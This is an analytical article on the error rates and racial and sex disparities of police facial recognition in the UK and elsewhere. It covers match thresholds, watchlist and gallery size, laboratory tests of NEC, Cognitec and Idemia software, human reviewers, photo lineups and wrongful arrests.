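| Watchlist | FPIR, all volunteers | FPIR, Black women | Black women's rate divided by the overall rate | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180,000 (tested) | 0.52% | 2.67% | 5 | Too large for normal use |
| 18,000 (estimated) | 0.052% | 0.267%, or 1 in 375 | 5 | Not equitable |
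| 1,800 (estimated) | 0.005% | 0.027%, or 1 in 3,700 | 5 | Equitable |

Shortening the list cuts everyone's false alert rate by the same factor. Black women still have five times the average rate, and white volunteers, who had no false alerts at this threshold, still have none. The system passes with the shorter list only because Black women's rate has fallen below one in 1,000.

*Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, a summary for police readers from Science & Technology in Policing, lists 63, 55 and 50 as thresholds that the laboratory considered. It reports that the differences were not statistically significant at 63 and 55, but omits the result at 50. A force that relied on this summary could lower the threshold to 50 to catch more people without knowing that the system had failed at that setting with the longer list.

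### Is one in 1,000 the right limit?

Absolute risk is a reasonable basis for judging a system. A woman walking past a camera cares how likely an officer is to stop her by mistake, and one in 3,700 is a much smaller risk than one in 375. Under a rule based only on ratios, a system that made two false alerts in a year could also fail because both happened to fall on one group, while a system that wrongly flagged one person in 50 from every group could pass.

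But a limit on the false alert rate does not limit the number of false alerts, which also depends on how many people the police scan. If a deployment scanned 3,000 Black women, the longer watchlist would produce about eight false alerts on average, and the shorter one 0.8. If the police used the shorter list but ran ten times as many deployments of that size, they would again get about eight false alerts, and the system would still count as equitable.

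In 2023, Mansfield wrote that the variation for the South Wales list was likely to be inconsequential unless the crowd was somewhat larger than 32,000, but the 2026 rule has no condition on crowd size. The crowd in Cardiff was about 7,000, while two of the London test days had crowds of 35,000 and 38,000.

The limit of one false alert per 1,000 people is also lenient compared with current deployments. It would allow 30 false alerts in a day from a crowd of 30,000, while the Metropolitan Police recorded 17 in more than nine months of 2026. Because the college wrote its guidance as a standard of accuracy, a system could pass with a rate of one in 2,000 for Black women and one in 200,000 for everyone else. A group can therefore bear nearly all of the errors even when its own rate is within the limit.

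The verdicts also rest on few people. At a threshold of 50, the Corsight test produced 21 false alerts on ten volunteers, and the group rates imply that Black women set off 16 of them. The standard error of Black women's 2.67% rate is 1.73 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be much lower or higher. On the central estimate, their rate would cross the limit at a watchlist of about 6,700 photos. Within one standard error, the crossing point ranges from about 4,100 to 19,000. That range includes 18,000, so the verdict on the list of that size is less certain than the central estimate suggests.

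The evidence for the gap itself is stronger. At a threshold of 40, which produces many more false alerts, the rate in the full gallery was 10.2% for Black women, 3.1% for Black men and at most 0.4% for white women and white men.

A small test can also make a system more likely to pass, because it has less power to detect a difference between groups. At a threshold of 55, the group rates imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts. The laboratory judged the system equitable because it found no statistically significant difference, though it acknowledged that seven alerts were too few to reveal one. Black women's estimated rate at this threshold, with a watchlist of 18,000, was 0.083%, or about one in 1,200, so the system would have met the limit anyway, though not by much.

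### False alerts in real deployments

Police forces scan far more people than any test can. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 live deployments between 6 January and 16 October, all at a threshold of 0.64 and with watchlists of about 15,000 to 19,000 photos. Its entries add up to about 4.65 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts, or about one confirmed false alert per 270,000 faces. The force also counts about 50 unconfirmed alerts as true. If all of those were false, the rate would be about one in 70,000.

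Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* names NEC as the force's supplier. In Mansfield's test, NEC's NeoFace made no false matches at a threshold of 0.64, and the street results are consistent with that. The 2026 deployments involved roughly 83 billion comparisons between a passer-by and a watchlist photo, or about five billion for each false alert. Mansfield's test involved about 0.7 billion, so at the same rate it would have produced 0.14 false alerts on average. A system that makes no errors in a test of 4,000 passes can therefore still make them regularly when police scan millions of faces.

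Other forces have published figures that look better or worse depending on the denominator. McConvey's *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success* (2026) reports that NEC also supplies the system in Western Australia, where police scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial and had nine incorrect alerts. The police put the error rate at 0.00065%. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) notes that the system raised only 292 alerts, so 3.08% of them were wrong. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which relays The Guardian's coverage. Both calculations are correct, but the police rate describes the risk to a passer-by, while the share of alerts that were wrong shows how far an officer can trust an alert.

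By June 2026, the British Transport Police's facial recognition trial at London stations had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

| Force | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Share of alerts that were false |
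| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | About 4.65 million | 17 | 270,000 | 0.6% |
| Western Australia Police, five months of 2026 | 1.38 million | 9 | 150,000 | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | Over 330,000 | 1 | 330,000 | 100% |

The rail trial has the lowest false alert rate per face but the worst record per alert, because the system found nobody the police were looking for. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that by September the police had scanned over 500,000 faces, and the system had still produced one false match and led directly to no arrests. A small number of alerts can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Biometric Update reports that Sussex Police called the technology "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts in three months, none of them false, but that result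 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5% of alerts being false.

None of these figures measures misses, because the police normally have no record of a listed person who walks past without an alert. So only a test with known volunteers can estimate TPIR. In Mansfield's main test runs, NeoFace recognised 85% of volunteers at a threshold of 0.60 and 79% at the stricter 0.64 that the Metropolitan Police now use.

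BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports the available figures on ethnicity, which cover September 2024 to September 2025. In that period the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and had ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the others for less than five minutes each. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant and noted that the sample was small.

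Whether that is right depends on who walked past the cameras. If each false alert were equally likely to fall on anyone scanned, there would be a less than 5% chance of eight or more out of ten falling on Black people, unless about half of those scanned were Black. The force could have scanned an unusually high share of Black people, since it deploys mainly in crime hotspots. South West Londoner reports that the force attributes demographic imbalances in its watchlist alerts to these locations. Even if the police's choice of locations explained the whole imbalance in false alerts, Black people would still bear most of them.

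A short stop can also be serious for the person stopped. Shaun Thompson, whom a live camera wrongly identified in London in February 2024, told the BBC that the experience was "intimidating" and "aggressive". He joined Big Brother Watch in a legal challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology. The force has since won a judicial review, after which its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, cited 12 false alerts in a year as evidence of accuracy. The force's 2026 deployment record does not give the ethnicity of the people who triggered its 17 false alerts, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether the imbalance has continued.

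## How the match threshold moves error between groups

In 2025, the National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The test used the same 401 volunteers and 180,000 custody photos as Mansfield. It shows how the match threshold can change which errors a model makes and whom they affect.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 mated searches, or 99.91%. It ranked the right person second in two of the others and could not process the photo in the third. For 28 probes with odd results, the testers marked the eye positions by hand, as a police operator can. The groups are practically equal on this measure, but it covers only searches for enrolled people, so the laboratory also ran non-mated searches at thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90.

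### False positives at 0.80, misses at 0.90

| Group | False positives at 0.70 | False positives at 0.80 | Misses at 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 17.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| All volunteers | 32.6% | 2.7% | 8.1% |

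At 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Black women account for nearly all of the last figure. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the true positive identification rate (TPIR) fell to 87% for Black volunteers, against 91% for white and 98% for Asian volunteers. The software now missed Black men most often, although they had hardly any false positives at 0.80. (The difference in misses between Black men and Black women narrowly failed the laboratory's test of statistical significance.)

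Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 also changes who the errors affect. At 0.80, they affect people in the gallery who look like the person in the probe and are usually from the same group. At 0.90, they affect the police and victims of crime or, in a missing person case, the missing person and their family.

Wilding and Boffey reported for Liberty Investigates and The Guardian that, at certain settings, false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women, which matches the rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at 0.80. The exact ratio is imprecise because the 0.1% for white women is about one search out of roughly 800. The gap is well supported, since the rate for Black women is nearly four standard errors above zero. At 0.70 the ratio shrinks to about five, but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 57. Lowering the threshold can therefore make a system look fairer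 by the ratio while putting many more Black women on candidate lists.

Separate thresholds would solve only part of the problem. With a threshold of 0.85 for Asian volunteers and 0.80 for white volunteers, the software would perform similarly on both groups, with TPIRs of 99.2% and 98.7% and FPIRs of 0.2% and 0.04%, respectively. Asian faces tend to score higher in both right and wrong matches, and a higher threshold corrects for that. No threshold in the results brings Black volunteers in line with the other two groups. At 0.85 they still have a higher FPIR (0.6%) and a lower TPIR (96.8%) than either group, so the model is worse at separating right matches from wrong ones for Black volunteers.

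### Who appears on the candidate lists

Equal numbers of searches for each group are useful in a test, but police searches are not evenly split. The laboratory therefore estimated who would appear at the top of the candidate lists if the probes had the same mix of groups as the population of England and Wales, or as the people police arrest. It made these estimates by reweighting its existing results by group.

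Let *w<sub>i</sub>* be the share of non-mated searches that are for group *i*, *F<sub>i</sub>* the chance that such a search returns anyone, and *q<sub>ij</sub>* the share of its top candidates who belong to group *j*. Group *j*'s share of all top candidates is then

∑<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* *F<sub>i</sub>* *q<sub>ij</sub>* / ∑<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* *F<sub>i</sub>*

The model determines *F* and *q* for a given gallery and threshold, while the police determine *w*.

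| Top candidates in non-mated searches | Equal probes, no threshold | Equal probes, 0.70 | Census profile, 0.70 | Arrest profile, 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian women | 17% | 20% | 17% | 4% |
| Asian men | 19% | 19% | 15% | 27% |
| Black women | 20% | 37% | 15% | 9% |
| Black men | 15% | 12% | 5% | 16% |
| White women | 17% | 8% | 33% | 14% |
| White men | 13% | 4% | 16% | 29% |
| Searches that return anyone | 100% | 34% | 15% | 13% |

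When the probes follow the arrest profile instead of including equal numbers from each group, Black women's share of top candidates falls from 37% to 9% and white men's rises from 4% to 29%. The laboratory therefore concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias.

The conclusion is about the make-up of the lists and does not make any single search fairer. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, Black women are 1% of people arrested and white men are 69%. Black women therefore appear as top candidates about nine times as often as their share of searches would suggest, and white men less than half as often.

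The first two columns also show why a share can mislead. A threshold of 0.70 protects everyone to some extent, but it protects white men far more, so Black women's share nearly doubles even though fewer of them appear. In 1,000 non-mated searches with equal probes, the number of Black women at the top of a list falls from about 200 to 126, while the number of white men falls from about 130 to 14.

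Arrests may also be a poor guide to whom the police search for. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which relays The Guardian's coverage, reports that people from ethnic minorities were 24% of the 271 people whom officers chose to scan in handheld searches in 2025, but 11% of those arrested in the area and about 7% of its population. Relative to arrests, officers were about two and a half times as likely to scan them as to scan white people. A calculation based on arrests would have missed this imbalance, although these scans did not search the national database.

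### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey, an earlier review by the laboratory had found that the software suggested more wrong people when the probe showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision the following month. Its documents record that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%.

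The council and the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, refused to tell the reporters which threshold police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test says that at the police setting, the software finds an enrolled person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, TPIR is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and rises only at lower thresholds, so the police setting is probably about 0.80 or below. The *Summary* also says that the software wrongly includes some groups more often "in a limited set of circumstances". In the test, those circumstances included every reported threshold from 0.80 down.

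The police had a serious argument for the lower setting. Candidates are only leads, which officers can dismiss, but officers can't follow up an offender who never appears on the list. The council's documents acknowledge that the higher threshold reduced bias, but say that it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". They also say that, by November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. This is limited reassurance, because the number of people police questioned after a wrong match is unknown.

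Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches waste police resources and harm the people named.

Much of this disagreement depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. The two percentages do not show this, and both of the invented cases below are consistent with them.

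| Per 100 searches | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Correct leads lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good photos, few suspects enrolled | 14 correct, 42 wrong | 14 correct, 0 wrong | 0 |
| Poor photos, many suspects enrolled | 45 correct, 11 wrong | 14 correct, 0 wrong | 31 |

In the first case, the higher threshold removes only strangers, so the police have fewer faces to check and miss no suspects. In the second, they miss two-thirds of the suspects they would have found. The laboratory's results for good photos support the first case, since raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost fewer than 2% of the right people. But real probe photos are often poor, and the forces' complaint makes more sense if the second case is closer to the truth. Counting confirmed identifications before and after the change would help show which case is closer, but counting potential matches would not,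 because they include the wrong people.

### The response and the events of 2026

A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the department had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" and that trained officers review every result. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the data protection regulator, called the late disclosure "disappointing" and asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity". William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said that proper oversight depends on timely publication of such research.

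The regulator was also auditing police forces, including retrospective searches by Leicestershire Police, according to ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the wider findings, published later that year, showed better compliance for live than for retrospective search. Areas that still needed work included checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias.

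On 4 November 2026, the government announced that it plans to legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for users of these systems, and an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. Its opening outline does not cover who would set a match threshold or whether the police would have to publish it.

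A week later, the police inspectorate reported on retrospective search. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the report, the inspectors still found an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office had expected the replacement to be running in 2026, so the finding suggests that forces were still using the old software during the inspection.

*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites the inspectorate's figure that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. That is well above the 56% in the police chiefs' documents. Police may have lowered the threshold again, but the two figures may also cover different databases, and the photos or the number of suspects enrolled may have changed.

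### A replacement that made no errors

The National Physical Laboratory tested Idemia's new algorithm on the same photos. Scores for the right person ranged from 3,981 to 18,922, while the highest score in each search for someone who was not enrolled ranged from 1,077 to 3,051. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, the software found every enrolled person and returned no strangers, so no group had any errors.

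Differences between groups in Idemia's results reappear outside that range, but they are smaller than Cognitec's. At a threshold where 2% of all non-mated searches produced a false positive, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. Cognitec's roughly hundredfold gap occurred at a similar overall false positive rate. At the much stricter threshold of 7,727, Idemia's software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, a statistically significant difference. The spokesperson's claim about bias is therefore true only within a range of settings.

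These results support the objection that deployment doesn't matter if a model is good enough, because context can only redistribute the errors the model makes. With Idemia's algorithm and photos like these, a threshold of 3,500 would give police every correct lead and no wrong names, so they would not have to choose between more leads and fewer wrong names.

The objection is right if the search uses a suitable threshold. It fails for searches without one, because they return strangers whenever the right person is not enrolled. Even with a suitable threshold, it is unclear whether finding no errors in this test means there would be none in police use.

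### What zero errors among 401 people can rule out

Suppose that a share *p* of the population has faces that cause the system to fail. The chance that none of them is among *n* randomly chosen volunteers is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3 / *n*

For all 401 volunteers, the limit is 0.7%, or about one person in 130. It is higher for smaller groups, at 3.4% for the 86 white men, 6.4% for the 45 Asian men and 12% for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. These limits assume that the volunteers, mostly acting extras, resemble the people police search for.

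If we count searches instead of people, the limit is stricter. There were no false positives in 3,914 non-mated searches, so the true rate is probably below one in 1,300. But the searches are not all independent, because each volunteer accounts for about ten of them. Even a rate of one in 1,300 would matter in national use, where the Home Office reports about 25,000 searches of the database a month. If half were non-mated, that rate would produce about ten false positives a month, without accounting for the larger gallery.

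The error-free result also excludes comparisons between the identical twins among the volunteers. Their scores against each other fell within the usual range for two photos of one person. If only one twin is enrolled, a search for the other could therefore return the wrong twin at any threshold in the error-free range.

### From 180,000 photos to 19 million

The national database holds about 106 times as many photos as the test gallery, so software that compares the searched face with each photo separately could produce about 106 times as many false matches per search for someone who isn't in the database.

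The Idemia results allow a rough estimate of what this would do. FPIR was 10% at a threshold of 1,860 and 1% at 2,343, so it fell tenfold over 483 points. The figures in between follow the same trend:

FPIR ≈ 10% × 10<sup>−(*T* − 1,860) / 483</sup>

where *T* is the threshold. The trend also predicts that the highest score in 3,914 non-mated searches would be about 3,100, close to the actual 3,051. Extending it to higher thresholds, and then to the larger gallery, gives the following estimates.

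| Threshold | Estimated FPIR with 180,000 photos | Estimated FPIR with 19 million photos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,052 | 0.03% | 3.5% |
| 3,500 | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 3,981 | 0.0004% | 0.04% |

With 12,500 non-mated searches a month, a threshold of 3,500 would produce about one false positive every two months in the small gallery and about 50 a month in the large one. The highest threshold in the range would still work well in the large gallery, producing about five false positives a month.

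These estimates for the large gallery may be much too high. If the new version's FPIR depends as little on gallery size as that of Idemia's earlier algorithms, the middle column also applies to the national database. The same scaling also seems to overestimate Cognitec's false positives. From an FPIR of 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80, it predicts a false positive in 94% of non-mated searches. But only 56% of all searches returned anything under the original police setting, which was probably no stricter.

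The estimates could also be too low, because the trend comes from strangers' scores and 19 million photos will include close relatives of many of the people police search for.

The mix of people will also differ. If the database had the same profile as arrests, it would hold about 13 million photos of white men and about 190,000 of Black women, which is over 400 times and six times as many as the test gallery holds. White men's false positive rate could then rise much more than Black women's. The balanced test therefore cannot show how large the gaps are in the national database, or even which group has the highest rate.

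### Good photos and police photos

Police probes are often far worse than the photos in these two tests, which were sharp and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. The inspectors found that some users had uploaded images that were blurred or showed several faces. The photos in the database can be poor too. Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that Scotland's biometrics watchdog heard of poor custody photos during a review of these searches. A poor custody photo can weaken every search for the person in it, even when the probe is sharp.

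The laboratory warns that photo quality can shift the scores of both right and wrong matches, so police may need to adjust the threshold. The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 therefore depends on this set of photos as much as on the algorithm. If a blurred probe photo lowers the right person's score to 2,500, a search with a threshold of 3,500 will miss them.

Police could recover such leads by lowering the threshold to 2,010. At that setting, 5% of non-mated searches in the test produced a false positive. The rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. The differences between groups defined by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant, but Black women had the highest rate, as they did with Cognitec's software.

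The Home Office's plans do not rule this out. Its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and that policing can consider changing them nationally "as a matter of operational policy". If forces find that the new software returns too few leads from poor photos, they could therefore ask for a lower threshold, as they did in 2024.

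## Human review of search results and wrongful arrests

Lowering the threshold gives reviewers more wrong candidates to reject. When an investigative search has no threshold, reviewers must do all the rejecting themselves. If the person in the probe image is not enrolled, every candidate is wrong, and the only correct response is to reject them all.

Grother and colleagues say that demographic differences in an algorithm's false positives do not matter in such a search, because the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100% for everyone and only the reviewer's errors count. They are right about the rate, and in the National Physical Laboratory's Cognitec test, with no threshold and equal numbers of searches for each group, each of the six groups supplied between 13% and 20% of the top candidates. But the laboratory also found that candidates tend to share the sex and ethnicity of the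 person in the probe, so the groups that police search for most will supply most of the candidates.

The argument also does not apply to all police searches. According to the inspectorate's figures, 26% of UK retrospective searches returned no possible match, which is possible only with a threshold. In systems with a threshold, the algorithm's demographic differences affect whether a reviewer sees any names.

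### How well reviewers compare faces

People are good at recognising friends in bad photos, but much worse at deciding whether two photos show the same stranger. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises three studies of people who review candidate lists. White and colleagues (2015) gave professional facial examiners a probe and the eight most similar photos from a gallery of over a million passport photos. The examiners were right about 70% of the time. Passport officers who used face recognition software daily, but lacked the examiners' specialist training, did about 20 percentage points worse, and no better than students.

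That study used software from before deep learning, but better software does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. Clothier and colleagues compared lists from older and newer algorithms. The newer algorithms were better at finding lookalikes, and reviewers did worse with their lists, both at picking out the right person and at rejecting lists that did not include that person.

Heyer and colleagues gave Australian government face examiners lists of 10, 50 and 100 photos. With longer lists, the examiners chose the wrong person more often and found the right one less often.

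How much a reviewer's mistakes matter depends on how often the police search for people who are not enrolled. Suppose a reviewer finds the right person in 70% of searches for enrolled people, and wrongly picks a stranger in 30% of searches for people who are not enrolled. The following results for 100 searches exclude wrong picks from lists that include the right person.

| Searches for people who are enrolled | Right leads | Wrong leads | Share of leads that are wrong |
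| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 56 | 6 | 10% |
| 50% | 35 | 15 | 30% |
| 20% | 14 | 24 | 63% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, so a police force that measures only its reviewers' test performance does not know how many of its leads are wrong.

People are also less accurate with faces of other races. Meissner and Brigham (2001) pooled three decades of research on memory for faces. People were 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it was of their own race, and 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for a familiar one if it was of another race. Those memory experiments are closer to a witness's task than a reviewer's, but Megreya, White and Burton (2011) found a similar disadvantage when people compared photos side by side. A search for a Black man returns mostly Black men, so a white reviewer may find it harder to judge those results than the results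 of a search for a white man.

Reviewers may also be influenced by the software they check. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces, and told some of them that a computer or another person had already judged whether the pair matched. The volunteers told faces apart equally well, but their ratings moved a full step along the scale towards the earlier judgement. A candidate's position in a list can have a similar effect. Dror and colleagues (2012) gave fingerprint examiners lists supposedly produced by a computer, and varied the position of the correct print. The examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. Software could avoid these effects by shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores.

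### Putting a lookalike in a photo lineup

After a reviewer picks a candidate, police in the United States often show a witness the candidate's photo along with five fillers, which are photos of people the police know to be innocent. Argueta and colleagues tested what happens when the search has found the wrong person.

The researchers chose eight Black men from MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photos, to play the culprits. For each one, they used ArcFace to find the most similar photo of somebody else in each of three galleries, which held 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 photos of Black men. The 104 participants, students at the University of Notre Dame, each worked through six culprits. They studied a photo of the culprit, then sorted eight more photos into those that showed him and those that did not, and could not continue until they got it right. After a minute's break, they looked at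 six lineup photos one at a time and said whether each was the culprit.

Some lineups contained the real culprit. The others contained the lookalike from one of the three galleries, so the right answer was to choose nobody. All lineups for a given culprit used the same fillers, which were the 21st to 25th most similar faces in the 5,000-photo gallery, after some exclusions.

In a fair lineup, witnesses should pick an innocent suspect about as often as any one filler. The table therefore estimates how often they pick an innocent suspect by dividing the share of filler choices by five.

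| Gallery searched | Average similarity of lookalike to culprit | Chose the lookalike | Chose a given filler (average) | Chose nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 photos | 0.18 | 8.2% | 6.4% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 photos | 0.25 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 photos | 0.41 | 20.2% | 8.5% | 37.5% |

The lookalike's risk was only slightly higher than a filler's with the two smaller galleries, but 2.4 times as high with the largest.

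The experiment is better evidence that a very close lookalike misleads witnesses than that the risk rises steadily with gallery size. Increasing the gallery from 500 to 5,000 photos made almost no difference. The result for the largest gallery comes from 21 choices in 104 lineups and only six lookalikes, so one or two unusually close matches could account for much of the increase. Two of the culprits were also new in that phase. However, real galleries are far larger and should contain closer lookalikes than any of these six.

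Argueta and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that the largest gallery made people more confident in their wrong choices. Average confidence was 6.2 out of 10 for the largest gallery, 5.4 for the 5,000-photo gallery and 5.8 for the 500-photo gallery. The largest gallery's average was significantly different, statistically, only from that of the 5,000-photo gallery. These averages also include people who chose a filler.

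### Why the witness is not an independent check

Suppose the police suspect a man because a car registered to him was near the crime. If he is innocent, he has no particular reason to look like the culprit, so a witness picking him out is evidence against him. But if the police suspect him because a face recognition search returned his photo as a close match to the culprit, a witness may pick him out because of the same resemblance, even if he is innocent.

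Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the identification:

odds of guilt after the lineup = odds before × P(witness picks him if guilty) / P(witness picks him if innocent)

In the experiment, participants picked the real culprit in 54.9% of the lineups that included him. They picked the lookalike from the smallest gallery 8.2% of the time and the one from the largest gallery 20.2% of the time. A pick would therefore multiply the odds of guilt by 6.7 (54.9 / 8.2) with the smallest gallery and by 2.7 (54.9 / 20.2) with the largest. If the chance of guilt was 10% before the lineup, a pick would raise it to 43% with the smallest gallery and 23% with the largest. The participants were students in a laboratory, and the numbers would differ for real witnesses, but a closer lookalike always makes an identification weaker evidence of guilt.

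Police could choose fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does. That would make the lineup fairer to an innocent suspect, but it would also make a guilty suspect harder for the witness to pick out.

Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who identify a suspect through face recognition may not hold a lineup unless they have other evidence against that person. Argueta and colleagues argue that such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. However, a detective could still count weak evidence, such as the suspect having once lived near the crime scene.

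### Three arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. The Michigan State Police had searched about 49 million photos using a still from the shop's surveillance video as the probe. The software returned 243 candidates, and the examiner chose an outdated driving licence photo of Williams that the software had ranked ninth for similarity.

Detroit police then put Williams's photo in a lineup. A security contractor who had watched the surveillance video but had not seen the theft picked him out. The software, the examiner and the contractor had all compared Williams with the same footage, so their agreement added little to the evidence. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest people based on a face recognition result alone, or on a lineup that directly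 follows one.

Porcha Woodruff's case, also in Detroit, did involve an eyewitness. In 2023, police investigating a carjacking searched with an image from surveillance video, and the software returned an old booking photo of her. For the lineup they used an old driving licence photo, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim had not mentioned a pregnancy when describing the culprit. Prosecutors dismissed the charges, but Woodruff lost her lawsuit against the police in 2025.

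In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan that February. They had searched police photos with a blurry image from a security camera, and the victim then picked him from a lineup. The New York Times reported that she had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than Williams, and that his phone's location data placed him around 12 miles away. Police held him for more than two days. Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

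Police made two of these arrests after the victim identified the suspect, which would normally be strong evidence. But in both cases, facts that did not depend on the face (a pregnancy, a man's height, a phone's location) were evidence against the match. Checking those facts would have tested the match better than showing the face to another person.

### What the cases can show about rates

Such cases show how an error can pass through several checks, but not how often this happens. The known US cases number in the dozens at most, and nobody has a reliable count of the searches, the wrong leads or the arrests that followed.

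Known cases are also unlikely to be typical. A wrongful arrest tends to become public when the person can prove their innocence, learns that police used face recognition, and finds a lawyer or reporter. Someone who has no alibi, or who pleads guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail, may never be counted.

For the same reason, the cases cannot show how much the algorithm contributes to racial disparities. Argueta and colleagues note that Black men have received the most attention in the known cases. The algorithm could explain that, but so could who police search for, who is in the galleries, or mistakes reviewers and witnesses make when identifying people of another race.

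For Britain, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner gives Home Office totals for each force's searches of the Police National Database in 2023–24, which range from 1,727 by South Wales Police to 31,078 by the Metropolitan Police. Of the 291,341 searches in the inspectorate's later total, about 216,000 returned at least one possible match. If one in 10,000 of those led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about 22 wrongful arrests a year, and if one in 100,000 did, there would be about two. A few publicised cases would be consistent with either rate.

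### Do trained review and corroboration prevent harm?

The UK government relies on human review to address bias in the Cognitec software. According to the Home Office, a trained operator first assesses the candidates. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence before acting. The department says these safeguards "have always been in place" and reduce the risk that police investigate the wrong person.

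Two reviews should catch more mistakes than one, but only if the second person judges independently. If two independent reviewers would each wrongly accept a particular lookalike 30% of the time, both will accept it 9% of the time. But the officer receives a match that a specialist has already confirmed. If that persuades the officer to agree, the figure stays close to 30%. Corroborating evidence that doesn't rely on comparing faces is a stronger safeguard.

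In November 2026, the police inspectorate found, in an inspection requested by the Home Office, that officers do not always follow these steps. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match. CaraComp reports that police also do not always record their use of the technology, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. These findings suggest that the safeguards, which were already in place, are not enough.

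The missing records also weaken the police chiefs' assurance that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. A force that does not record a search cannot easily trace an arrest back to it. New Statesman (2026) has since reported that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton after a face recognition match by Thames Valley Police.

Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that the inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face recognition and to search relevant databases before closing any investigation. These searches could solve crimes that police would otherwise give up on. But the cases police are about to close usually have little other evidence, so a wrong match is hardest to detect in them.

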